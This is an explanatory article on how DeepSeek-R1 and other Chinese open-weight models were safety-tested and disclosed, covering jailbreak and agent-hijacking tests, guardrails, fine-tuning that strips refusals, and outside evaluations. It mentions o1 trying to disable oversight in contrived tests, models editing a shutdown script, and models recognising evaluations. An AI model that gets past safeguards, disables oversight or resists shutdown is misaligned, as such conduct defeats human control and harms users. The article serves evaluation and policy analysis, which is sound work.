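# Safety testing disclosures for DeepSeek-R1 and other Chinese open-weight AI models

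## What safety disclosures contain, and why downloadable models need different ones

A safety disclosure is published information about how someone tested an AI model for harm and what the results were. Since January 2025, when the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Chinese companies have released many of the world's strongest downloadable models, usually with little or no such information. It matters how much a reader could learn about a model's safety on the day it came out, because that is the last point at which the developer can still decide not to release it.

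These models are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify their weights, the trained parameters that determine what a model outputs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often call such models open source, although the developers rarely publish the training data and code as well. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, wrote the framework together. Z.AI is one of several Chinese developers that name general AI as their goal, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level.

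Adoption of Chinese open-weight models is growing around the world, including in the United States (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). The US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models (MacCarthy, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). A company choosing one of these models on release day therefore depends a good deal on what the developer decided to publish.

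### What developers publish

The longest document is usually the technical report, in which the developer explains how it built and trained the model and reports the model's scores on standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The report may have a chapter or a paragraph on safety, or it may have many pages of benchmark scores and no safety results. If the developer describes its safety tests, an expert can check the method.

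A model card is shorter and sits next to the download on a site such as Hugging Face, the best-known public library of open-weight models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most-downloaded models there in January 2026 and found cards for 498 of them, 376 of which had safety-specific fields. Many of the safety sections were general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", with no test method and no record of the conditions under which its behaviour got worse. How often a model was downloaded was almost unrelated to how much its card contained. Cards for Alibaba's Qwen models were mostly sparse, while those for DeepSeek's ranged from sparse to fairly full. Only 106 of the 500 models came with an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses but is not evidence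 of how a model behaves.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a similar imbalance across 100 model cards. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of the cards, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

Developers use a system card to report a model's safety tests, their results and the safeguards in place. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta formalised the idea on the argument that risk arises in the whole product (the "system"), not in the model alone. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, a closed model, is a full example, with attacks by several outside teams, assessments of biological and cybersecurity risk, and tests for deception. Readers can see which harms the company looked for and dispute the results. But the company chose the tests and evaluated the results itself, a bias that Chae and colleagues concede for developer documentation generally.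 Results for a whole product also may not apply to a model that people download and run on its own.

A risk policy, often called a frontier safety framework, sets out which risks a developer tests for and what results would delay or block a release. DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. Outsiders can hold a company to such a policy, but it doesn't show that any particular model passed the tests, or even that anyone ran them.

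### What "safety testing" can mean

The simplest test is for refusal. An evaluator sends a model plainly harmful requests, such as one for a threatening letter to a neighbour, and counts how many it turns down. A low count means that anyone can get the harmful answer by asking. A high count is reassuring about casual users and not much else, since people who mean harm will rephrase. (The count can also be too high. A model that refused everything would get full marks and be useless, so a careful evaluator mixes in harmless requests.)

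Jailbreak tests use prompts written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, for example by presenting the request as a line in a play. Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that succeed, so a lower rate is better.

Agent hijacking is a related weakness in which the victim is the user. An AI agent carries out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser, and it reads material written by strangers as it works. An attacker can hide instructions in that material to divert the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. For example, a user asks for a summary of the morning's email, one message contains an instruction to forward the user's files, and the agent forwards them. Because the user never made a harmful request, a good refusal score is little evidence that a model resists hijacking.

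An attack success rate depends on the testers' methods as well as on the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body and part of the standards agency NIST, showed this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. Its staff attacked agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for the same model, and the best of those worked 81% of the time. Across five hijacking tasks, trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The average also doesn't show what an attacker stood to gain, because the five tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom.

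A good score therefore means that the model resisted the specific attacks tested, over the number of attempts made. A bad score is stronger evidence, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Comparisons between models tested on the same attacks are also fairly reliable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. CAISI had also found this kind of gap between DeepSeek's models and the leading American ones. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not vice versa.

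A capability test measures what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, whether or not it would normally do so. Testers might give it a program with a planted flaw and see whether it can use the flaw to break in. Here, a high score is worrying because it means a user who gets past the model's refusals will get real help. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model to perform at its best.

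Capability scores also need a point of comparison. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company found that the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which were already public, did about as well, so releasing gpt-oss-120b added less risk than its score alone would suggest. OpenAI's testing also lets readers compare the biology skills of the two Chinese models.

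A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has the chance. Testers might give a model a routine office task, let it find a note saying that an administrator will soon shut it down, and leave the shutdown script where the model can edit it. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek's policy makes the same distinction between ability and tendency: a model that can deceive may still have no tendency to do so.

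If the model edits the script, the testers know that the behaviour occurs in at least one setting, however contrived. If it leaves the script alone, they learn less, because the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, which makes testing before release harder.

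*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) summarises the DeepSeek policy as three questions: what the model can do, whether it is willing to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Refusal and jailbreak tests belong under the third question, so a developer that publishes only refusal rates has answered only part of one question.

### Two layers of protection, and only one in the download

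Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour that the developer trains into the weights, so every copy of the model includes them. Guardrails are separate filters that a provider runs on its own machines to check what users send to the model and what the model sends back. A person who downloads the weights does not get these filters.

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to a model through its developer's website. The model refuses 60 and the guardrail stops another 30, so the service fails 10 times. The evaluator then sends the same requests to a downloaded copy, which runs without the guardrail. The model again refuses 60, but the download fails on the other 40.

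| Invented example: 100 harmful requests | Model refuses | Guardrail stops | Harmful answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 60 | 30 | 10 | 10% |
| Download, as released | 60 | No guardrail | 40 | 40% |
| Download, refusal training fully removed | 0 | No guardrail | 100 | 100% |

The bottom row is the extreme case, and a real altered copy might answer fewer requests. Not all of those answers would be dangerous, because a model can agree to help and then help badly. Evaluators therefore need capability tests as well.

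The 10% and the 40% are both correct, but a company that published only the 10% would mislead everyone who downloaded the model, because that figure describes the version on its website. DeepSeek published R1's results both with and without its guardrail in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the model's release.

Some developers offer a separate filter for download alongside the model, as Alibaba does with Qwen3Guard. Tse and colleagues consider such add-ons worthwhile because they help prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated misuse. But whoever runs the model decides whether to use them, so a developer cannot count them as protection against a determined user.

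### What changes once the weights are out

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model that was getting over 3 million downloads a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own page, but every existing copy would have kept working. No one can ensure that all existing copies receive a safety update either, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts.

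People can also remove the refusal training from the weights. This can happen to closed models too, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable them. A business that adapts a model to its own work using harmless data may also weaken the refusals without noticing. Most people who misuse a model do not need the skill to alter it themselves, because one capable team can publish an altered copy for everyone else.

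The largest models need so much computing power to run and retrain that Tse and colleagues attribute the risk from frontier open-weight models mainly to well-resourced actors. That conclusion suits a company that releases such models, though the hardware costs are real. It is also in tension with the framework's warning that ordinary users can download and run altered copies.

The version of a downloadable model on the release page is thus only one of the versions people will use. An adequate disclosure would include results without guardrails and a worst-case test, in which the developer removes the safeguards and measures what the model can then do. OpenAI reported such a test for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues found no other example in the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. They looked for five practices particularly relevant to open-weight models, including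 filtering dangerous training data and releasing the model in stages. The documentation for DeepSeek's R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 had nothing on any of the five, and Alibaba's Qwen3 had one to three sentences on data filtering. The gap is not limited to Chinese models. The documentation for models from Google, Microsoft and IBM had something on filtering but nothing on the other four practices.

Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean that nobody did the work. A developer may have skipped a test, run it without publishing the results, or lacked a good method, and a reader could not tell which on release day.

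A later review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), covered 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most met none.

Tse and colleagues would ask for only simplified evaluation of models well below the frontier, since these add little to what people can already get. That is a fair reason to test a small or dated model less, but it applies poorly to R1, whose appeal was that it came close to the best closed models of its day.

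Open weights partly make up for sparse safety disclosures, because outsiders can test the model itself without the developer's permission and examine it more closely than they could a closed one. But they can start only once the weights are public. A bad result may then persuade people to avoid the model or add their own filters, though copies already downloaded stay in use.

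## The release of DeepSeek-R1 and the first outside tests, January to March 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. In the announcement, DeepSeek (2025) compared R1 to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and told people to "Distill & commercialize freely!" but did not mention safety. The company's app soon led Apple's download chart and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Within a few weeks, several outside groups had published safety results for R1. The models they tested are all now obsolete, but the results shaped R1's reputation months before DeepSeek published its own.

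### What came with the download

DeepSeek released eight models. R1 was the main one, and R1-Zero was its experimental forerunner. The other six were smaller "distilled" models, which DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's answers.

On the same day, DeepSeek uploaded R1's licence file, which contains the MIT License, a permissive software licence with no list of forbidden uses. DeepSeek states in R1's model card that the licence allows any modification, including using R1 to train other models. The licence also permits someone to remove R1's refusals and publish the result.

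Most of the card is benchmark scores and advice on running the model. For better performance, DeepSeek recommended putting all instructions in the user's message and not using a system prompt, the standing instructions in which a company usually sets rules for a model's conduct. A business that followed this advice would lose one of the usual places for safety instructions, and the card has no safety section to suggest an alternative.

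The technical report is a better source. Its first preprint version, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is dated 22 January. The current text is a later, expanded version, so it does not show what readers had that month. Apart from a remark in the introduction that this kind of training can align models with "social values", the January version discusses safety in two places.

DeepSeek described training R1 in four stages. The company first fine-tuned an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on thousands of worked examples of reasoning. It then trained the model on mathematics, coding and science problems using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and receives a reward for good ones. In the third stage, it fine-tuned V3-Base again on about 800,000 samples, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems and the rest tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. The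 last stage was more reinforcement learning, on prompts of all kinds, to make the model more helpful and harmless.

DeepSeek trained R1 for helpfulness and harmlessness using a reward model (a separate model that scores answers roughly as a human rater would). It scored only the final summary for helpfulness, but the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmlessness. Scoring the reasoning for harm was sensible because users can read it, and a polite refusal does little good if the dangerous details appear above it. But DeepSeek did not report which harms the training covered, how many prompts it used or how often R1 gave harmful answers before and after it.

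The other passage explains why R1 scored lower than the older V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. R1 got 63.7% right and V3 got 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed this mainly to R1's refusing certain questions after "safety RL", and wrote that the model could have scored over 70% without it. The implied loss of at least six percentage points is the only figure in the paper that bears on safety training. The training evidently led R1 to refuse much more than requests for dangerous help. The paper does not say which questions R1 refused, though politically sensitive ones are the obvious guess.

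None of the 21 rows in the main results table is a test for harm. The paper ends with four areas for future work: general capability, mixed languages, sensitivity to the wording of prompts, and software engineering.

Of the eight models, only R1 went through the stage that rewarded harmlessness. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. It trained the distilled models on the 800,000 samples without reinforcement learning, which it left to other researchers. The distilled models may have picked up refusals from the samples or kept some from the models they were built on (one was built on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which already had safety training), but the paper reports no test of this. Far more people could run a distilled model than R1, because R1 has 671 billion parameters and the smallest distilled model has 1.5 billion.

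### What OpenAI had published about o1

DeepSeek's paper compared R1 with OpenAI's o1, reporting scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. OpenAI (2024) had published a long system card for o1 six weeks before R1 came out.

OpenAI tested o1's refusals with several sets of prompts, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. On a difficult set of harmful requests, o1 gave a safe answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran four kinds of jailbreak test and measured social bias and how often o1 invented facts. Another model checked about 100,000 responses from o1-preview, an early version, for signs of deception and flagged 0.17% of them.

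Outside groups also tested o1, and some of their findings were unflattering. In a contest on a platform run by Gray Swan, 6% of attempts to get harmful text succeeded, slightly more than against GPT-4o. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave o1 strong instructions to pursue a goal in contrived situations, and o1 tried to disable its oversight in 5% of them. METR, a research nonprofit, tested how well o1 could carry out long tasks on its own. The US and British government AI safety institutes also tested a version before release, but OpenAI left their results out of o1's system card.

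OpenAI then rated o1 for four catastrophic risks. It rated the model low for cybersecurity and autonomy, and medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It gave the medium rating for weapons because it found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI's rules barred it from releasing a model rated above medium after safeguards. The card also lists the safeguards, which range from filtering the training data to suspending users.

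DeepSeek published almost nothing comparable for R1. The only real overlap was SimpleQA, the English-language counterpart of the factual test described above. DeepSeek published no refusal or jailbreak rates, no bias or deception tests, no outside assessments and no ratings of dangerous capabilities. The missing weapons assessment matters most. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 75.7%. GPQA Diamond doesn't test weapons knowledge, but the scores were close enough to make people wonder whether R1 could give an expert similar help, and DeepSeek had published nothing that would answer that question.

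The o1 card was an imperfect model to follow. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that much of the testing was on earlier versions, not the one customers received. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that OpenAI also launched its Deep Research tool in early February 2025 without a card, apparently in breach of its own voluntary commitment. Some of o1's safeguards, such as suspending accounts, cannot apply to people who run R1 on their own machines. Reporting refusal rates, jailbreak rates and the results of weapons tests would still have made sense for R1.

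### Cisco's 50 out of 50

On 31 January, researchers at Cisco, the networking company, and the University of Pennsylvania published the most widely reported result, a 100% attack success rate against R1. Cisco drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 that covers cybercrime, misinformation and other harms. For each request, a program searched for a wording that the model would answer, and the attack counted as a success if it found one. Software detected refusals and people checked the successes. Fortune (2025) described the test, not quite accurately, as 50 common jailbreak prompts. The test cost less than $50.

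R1 looked less exceptional beside the other models. SecurityWeek reported a failure rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview and between 36% and 96% for the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the 36% rate, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 had the 96% rate, according to Futurism. The rate was 86% for GPT-4o and 64% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

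*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, misreported those last two figures as the shares of harmful prompts that GPT-4o and Gemini had blocked. If GPT-4o had blocked 86%, its attack success rate would have been 14%, but the lowest rate in the test was 26%. The error made GPT-4o, one of the weaker performers, appear to be the strongest, in an article that urged the US government to ban DeepSeek.

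How much can 50 requests establish? Suppose the attack would succeed on some fraction *p* of all requests like these. The chance that 50 random requests all succeed is *p* multiplied by itself 50 times. If *p* is 98%, that happens 36% of the time, and if *p* is 95%, about 8% of the time. The usual exact 95% interval ends where the chance falls to 2.5%:

*p*^50 = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929

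Even though all 50 attacks succeeded, R1's true attack success rate could be as low as about 93%. The bound is slightly tighter because Cisco drew the 50 prompts from a fixed list of 400, of which R1 could have resisted up to 26. The same method gives much wider ranges for most of the other models.

| Model in Cisco's test | Successful attacks out of 50 | Attack success rate | Exact 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
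| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86% to nearly 100% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 64% | 49% to 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

Assuming Cisco tested every model with the same 50 requests, Llama resisted two that R1 did not, and R1 resisted none that Llama did not. If the two models were equally resistant, a split this uneven would occur by chance half the time. GPT-4o resisted seven requests that R1 did not, with none the other way round, a split that would occur by chance about once in 64 tries. The gap of 37 requests between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance. The test therefore shows that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than the best American models of the day and probably somewhat easier than GPT-4o. It does not show that R1 was worse than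 Llama, the only other open-weight model in the table.

These ranges account only for random sampling, not for the choice of attack, the judge or the way Cisco ran each model. Cisco did not say in its post whether it tested R1 from downloaded weights or through a hosted service. If it used the weights, the guardrails around o1-preview and the other closed models may explain part of the gap.

It is also unclear how dangerous the answers were. Cisco reported that every request got an "affirmative answer" but gave no examples, and readers in the comments asked for some.

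Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test results offer little support for this. The most resistant model, o1-preview, was also a reasoning model, and OpenAI credits reinforcement learning and reasoning with making the o1 family harder to jailbreak. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o were not reasoning models and did nearly as badly as R1. To test the idea, Cisco would have needed to compare versions of the same model trained with and without those methods. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put less work into making R1 resist jailbreaks.

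Cisco also had a commercial interest in the test. Its post recommends that businesses buy third-party guardrails and mentions that the testing method resembles the one in AI Defense, a Cisco product. However, the post gives the sample, the source of the prompts and the metric, so other researchers could run a similar test. Cisco staff members Conley and Chang (2026) have since cautioned in *Proprietary Problems* that a success rate from single-message prompts alone may be an "insufficient basis" for decisions about safety, because the models rank differently in longer conversations.

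### Enkrypt AI's ratios

Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety testing and compliance tools, also tested R1 in January. Its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) rates the model's risk as high in every main category, including information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the company's tests, R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output and four times as likely to write insecure code. It was also four times as toxic as GPT-4o and three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus.

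An elevenfold gap is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could mean 11% against 1% or 88% against 8%. Enkrypt's summary of the findings includes neither the rates nor the number of prompts.

Bias is the exception, because Enkrypt's detailed results weaken its headline claim. Enkrypt prompted R1 to link qualities, emotions or jobs to groups defined by race, religion, gender or health, and 83% of these attempts produced biased output. But it found similar levels of bias in GPT-4o and o1. The headline's "three times" figure compares R1 with the only model that did clearly better.

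The CSIS commentary repeats a claim that criminals are 11 times as likely to exploit DeepSeek as other AI models. The figure appears to be Enkrypt's ratio, but Enkrypt measured a model's answers in a test, not the behaviour of criminals.

Enkrypt's conflict of interest is at least as direct as Cisco's. Enkrypt ran the tests with its own product and soon announced a "safety-aligned" version of R1. I would not be surprised by a large gap between R1 and o1 on harmful output, since Cisco also found one, but the elevenfold figure doesn't help establish how large it is.

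### Two studies in Chinese

In February a team at China Unicom, a large state-owned phone company, published what it believed to be the first safety evaluation of R1 in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used CHiSafetyBench, a benchmark that follows a Chinese government standard for generative AI services. The questions, none of which were jailbreaks, covered discrimination, violations of "values", commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and requirements for specific services.

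In the first part of the study, models answered multiple-choice questions about which content was risky. R1 got 71.4% right, compared with 84.2% for V3 and 91.1% for the best model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B. In the second part, models received risky questions they should refuse. R1 refused 67.6% of them, compared with 59.8% for V3 and 77.7% for the best Qwen model. The comparison models were older Chinese ones, so the results don't show how R1 compared with o1 or Claude.

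Surprisingly, graders judged none of R1's answers harmful, only weeks after Cisco had reported a 100% failure rate. The two results are compatible because Cisco was trying to trick the model, used different requests, in English, and defined failure differently. But the zero is also somewhat doubtful. Zhang and colleagues' example of bad behaviour shows R1 suggesting ways to bring about age discrimination through workplace culture, which evidently did not count as a harmful answer.

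R1's refusal rate also varied widely by topic. It refused 94% of the questions about violations of values, the highest rate of any model, but only 32% of those about discrimination. On the multiple-choice questions about values, it scored 65%, far below V3's 92%. One published example may help explain the low score. Asked about sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef in the South China Sea, R1 chose none of the options and gave what the researchers call a safe response. If they marked such replies as wrong, R1 lost points for declining to answer, much as DeepSeek had described for Chinese SimpleQA.

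In March, the same team evaluated the six distilled models in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). Four of the six scored 3.5 to 9.8 percentage points lower on the multiple-choice questions than the models they came from. The team concluded that distillation tends to weaken safety.

That comparison is flawed for five of the six models. DeepSeek says it built them from plain base models, such as Qwen2.5-14B, but the China Unicom team compared them with the "Instruct" versions, which have had extra training to follow instructions. Only the largest model was compared with its actual starting point, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its multiple-choice score fell from 87.4% to 82.6%, but its refusal rate rose slightly and its harm rate fell from 6.9% to 3.5%.

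In the second half of the March study, the team fine-tuned R1 and the distilled models on about 50,000 safety instructions and reasoning problems. Refusals of risky questions rose by about 18 percentage points, with no notable loss on tests of mathematics, science and coding. The safety examples covered some of the same subjects as the safety benchmark, and the team did not report testing the new versions against jailbreaks, so the gain may not extend to other subjects or to jailbreak attempts. Even so, the result suggests that DeepSeek could have made R1 refuse more without giving up its reasoning ability.

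### Anthropic's bioweapons test

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most alarming claim with the least evidence in an interview with Schneider (2025), published in *ChinaTalk* on 5 February. He said that when Anthropic tested whether DeepSeek would produce information about bioweapons, its performance was "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested". TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025) reports that he also said DeepSeek had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating such information, and that Anthropic routinely runs this test on AI models.

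Amodei did not give the number of questions, the success rate or the other models' scores. Anthropic could have released these figures without publishing the bioweapons questions themselves, which there are good reasons to withhold. "No blocks" describes only whether R1 refused, not whether its answers would have helped anyone make a weapon.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei was campaigning on policy at the time. In the same conversation, according to ChinaTalk's transcript, he described DeepSeek as a new competitor and argued for tighter controls on AI chip sales to China. Some Chinese commentators seized on this. One WeChat account, translated in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, agreed that AI safety matters but warned against people who use it as a shield for "technological hegemony". Amodei also said that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy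 Anthropic's safety methods, which suggests that undermining a rival was not his only interest.

Anthropic's claim may be true even though it is a competitor, since it had more experience with such tests than most. Because there are no figures to check, the claim is best treated as a reason for someone else to run the test.

### The American models that lost their safeguards too

On 3 February, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI published the most important reply to all this, *Illusory Safety*. In it, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when someone fine-tunes a model (trains it further) to remove its refusals. The question also applied to some closed models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune certain models through their services.

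The team tested the largest distilled version of R1 alongside GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which were the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered for fine-tuning. They gave each model a standard set of harmful requests and scored the answers on how specific and convincing they were, so that vague or useless answers counted for less. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every request, and Gemini had the highest harmfulness score, at 6%. After fine-tuning, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused.

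A determined person could remove the safeguards from R1's distilled model, but could do the same to a leading American model through its maker's own service. This weakens the idea that DeepSeek's safeguards were uniquely flimsy. Before its safeguards were removed, the distilled model also refused nearly every plainly harmful request, which does not fit the view that the R1 models had almost no safety training. However, this one was built on a Meta model that already had some.

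The reply is limited because Murphy and colleagues had not yet fine-tuned the full R1, and Claude 3 Haiku was a small model, much less capable than Anthropic's best. They also found that their automated judge could be fooled. One altered version of the R1 model scored over 93% even though its answers had become much worse. They read the answers behind their main result to check that they were detailed.

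Nor does fine-tuning have much to do with what Cisco measured. Someone with a jailbreak needs only to type, and on that test the differences between models were real. When Murphy and colleagues tried about a dozen jailbreaks on the full R1, they found it "somewhat less robust" than the others, particularly on requests about fraud, vandalism and cybercrime, though the gap varied a lot from one jailbreak to the next. That is a milder verdict than Cisco's, from a group with no security product to promote in the post. (DeepSeek did not fix the weakness quickly. In 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* put success rates against DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 98% to 100%.)

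Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attack on the closed models, and criticised the American companies for not having one. Those companies could still add a filter, but DeepSeek could not do so for copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

Murphy and colleagues therefore wanted developers to test any model that people can fine-tune, open or closed, both before and after adding safeguards. They also wanted developers to assume that the model would help with any request to the full extent of its abilities. OpenAI had done part of this for o1 by including versions without the extra safety training in its tests of dangerous capabilities, but DeepSeek had published no such test for R1.

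## DeepSeek's safety report in Nature, September 2025

DeepSeek published its first detailed safety results for R1 on 17 September 2025, almost eight months after it released the weights. The results appeared in the supplement to its peer-reviewed *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. By then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

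DeepSeek reported many of the results both with the guardrail used on its own service and without it, as in the downloadable model. The difference was largest for jailbreaks, where 4.3% of answers were unsafe with the guardrail and 85.9% without it.

### How the guardrail works

DeepSeek calls its guardrail the "risk control system". After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, it sends the message and R1's answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, with a long set of instructions. V3 writes a short analysis and lists any rules the answer breaks. The system then decides whether to retract the exchange.

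DeepSeek printed all 11 rules in the instructions in full. Some cover obvious dangers, such as advice on making weapons, hacking or self-harm. Others are about public order. R1 should follow "local policies" and should not predict earthquakes or stock market crashes, or teach people to get around network restrictions. Some of the refusals counted below may therefore have little to do with danger. Under the first rule, V3 must look out for jailbreaks, and a disclaimer does not excuse an unsafe answer.

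The keyword list is the weak point, because V3 never reviews a dangerous request that contains none of the listed words. DeepSeek published neither the list nor an estimate of how many such requests get through. V3 also reviews requests only after R1 has answered, and DeepSeek did not say whether users can read an answer before the system retracts it.

### Six public benchmarks

DeepSeek compared R1 and V3 with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 72B on six safety benchmarks. It copied the scores for four of them from HELM, an independent evaluation site at Stanford, in April 2025. These were Simple Safety Tests (plainly harmful requests), BBQ (social bias), Anthropic Red Team (prompts from people who had tried to make an Anthropic model misbehave) and XSTest, which also checks for needless refusals. DeepSeek itself ran Do-Not-Answer, another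 set of requests a model should refuse, and HarmBench, the collection Cisco had used.

The supplement to the *Nature* paper reports R1's HELM score on prompts that Anthropic had collected earlier, but it describes no new attacks on R1 by human testers. tech360.tv did not make this distinction when it reported that the paper included "red-team" tests based on an Anthropic framework, in which testers try to draw harmful speech out of a model.

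| Safety score, higher is safer | HarmBench | HarmBench, no guardrail | Average of six | Average, no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% | Not given | 94.6% | Not given |
| o1 | 84.0% | Not given | 93.6% | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | Not given | 92.2% | Not given |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0% | Not given | 95.3% | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.0% | 67.0% | 96.3% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning hidden | 96.3% | 58.0% | 96.0% | 89.7% |
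| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.3% | 35.0% | 95.0% | 85.9% |

With the guardrail, R1's average was slightly higher than those of Claude and o1. Without it, R1 had the lowest average in the table.

The downloadable model is probably less safe than even the lower average suggests. DeepSeek gave a separate score without the guardrail only for HarmBench and reused the same scores for the other five tests. R1's HarmBench score fell by 54 points, which lowered its six-test average by nine. DeepSeek did not explain whether any guardrail affected the other five scores.

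DeepSeek also counted a request as safely handled whenever a guardrail blocked it, which helps explain the high scores with the guardrail.

DeepSeek blamed R1's low HarmBench score on requests that infringe intellectual property, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". If so, the result is much less worrying, but copyright is unlikely to explain all of it. R1 failed on 65% of HarmBench, so copyright requests would have to make up about two-thirds of the test to account for every failure, and they are only one of the four kinds of request DeepSeek lists. DeepSeek did not break the score down by kind.

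When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning, the model's HarmBench score without the guardrail rose from 35% to 58%. Evidently R1 often wrote something harmful while reasoning and then gave an acceptable final answer. DeepSeek's harmlessness training had covered the reasoning too, but these scores suggest it worked less well there.

### The 1,120 questions and the AI judge

DeepSeek also wrote its own test. Staff divided unsafe content into 28 categories, wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. The categories fall into four groups: discrimination, illegal acts, harm to people, and ethics. Discrimination has eight categories and 320 questions, while cybercrime has only one category and 40 questions.

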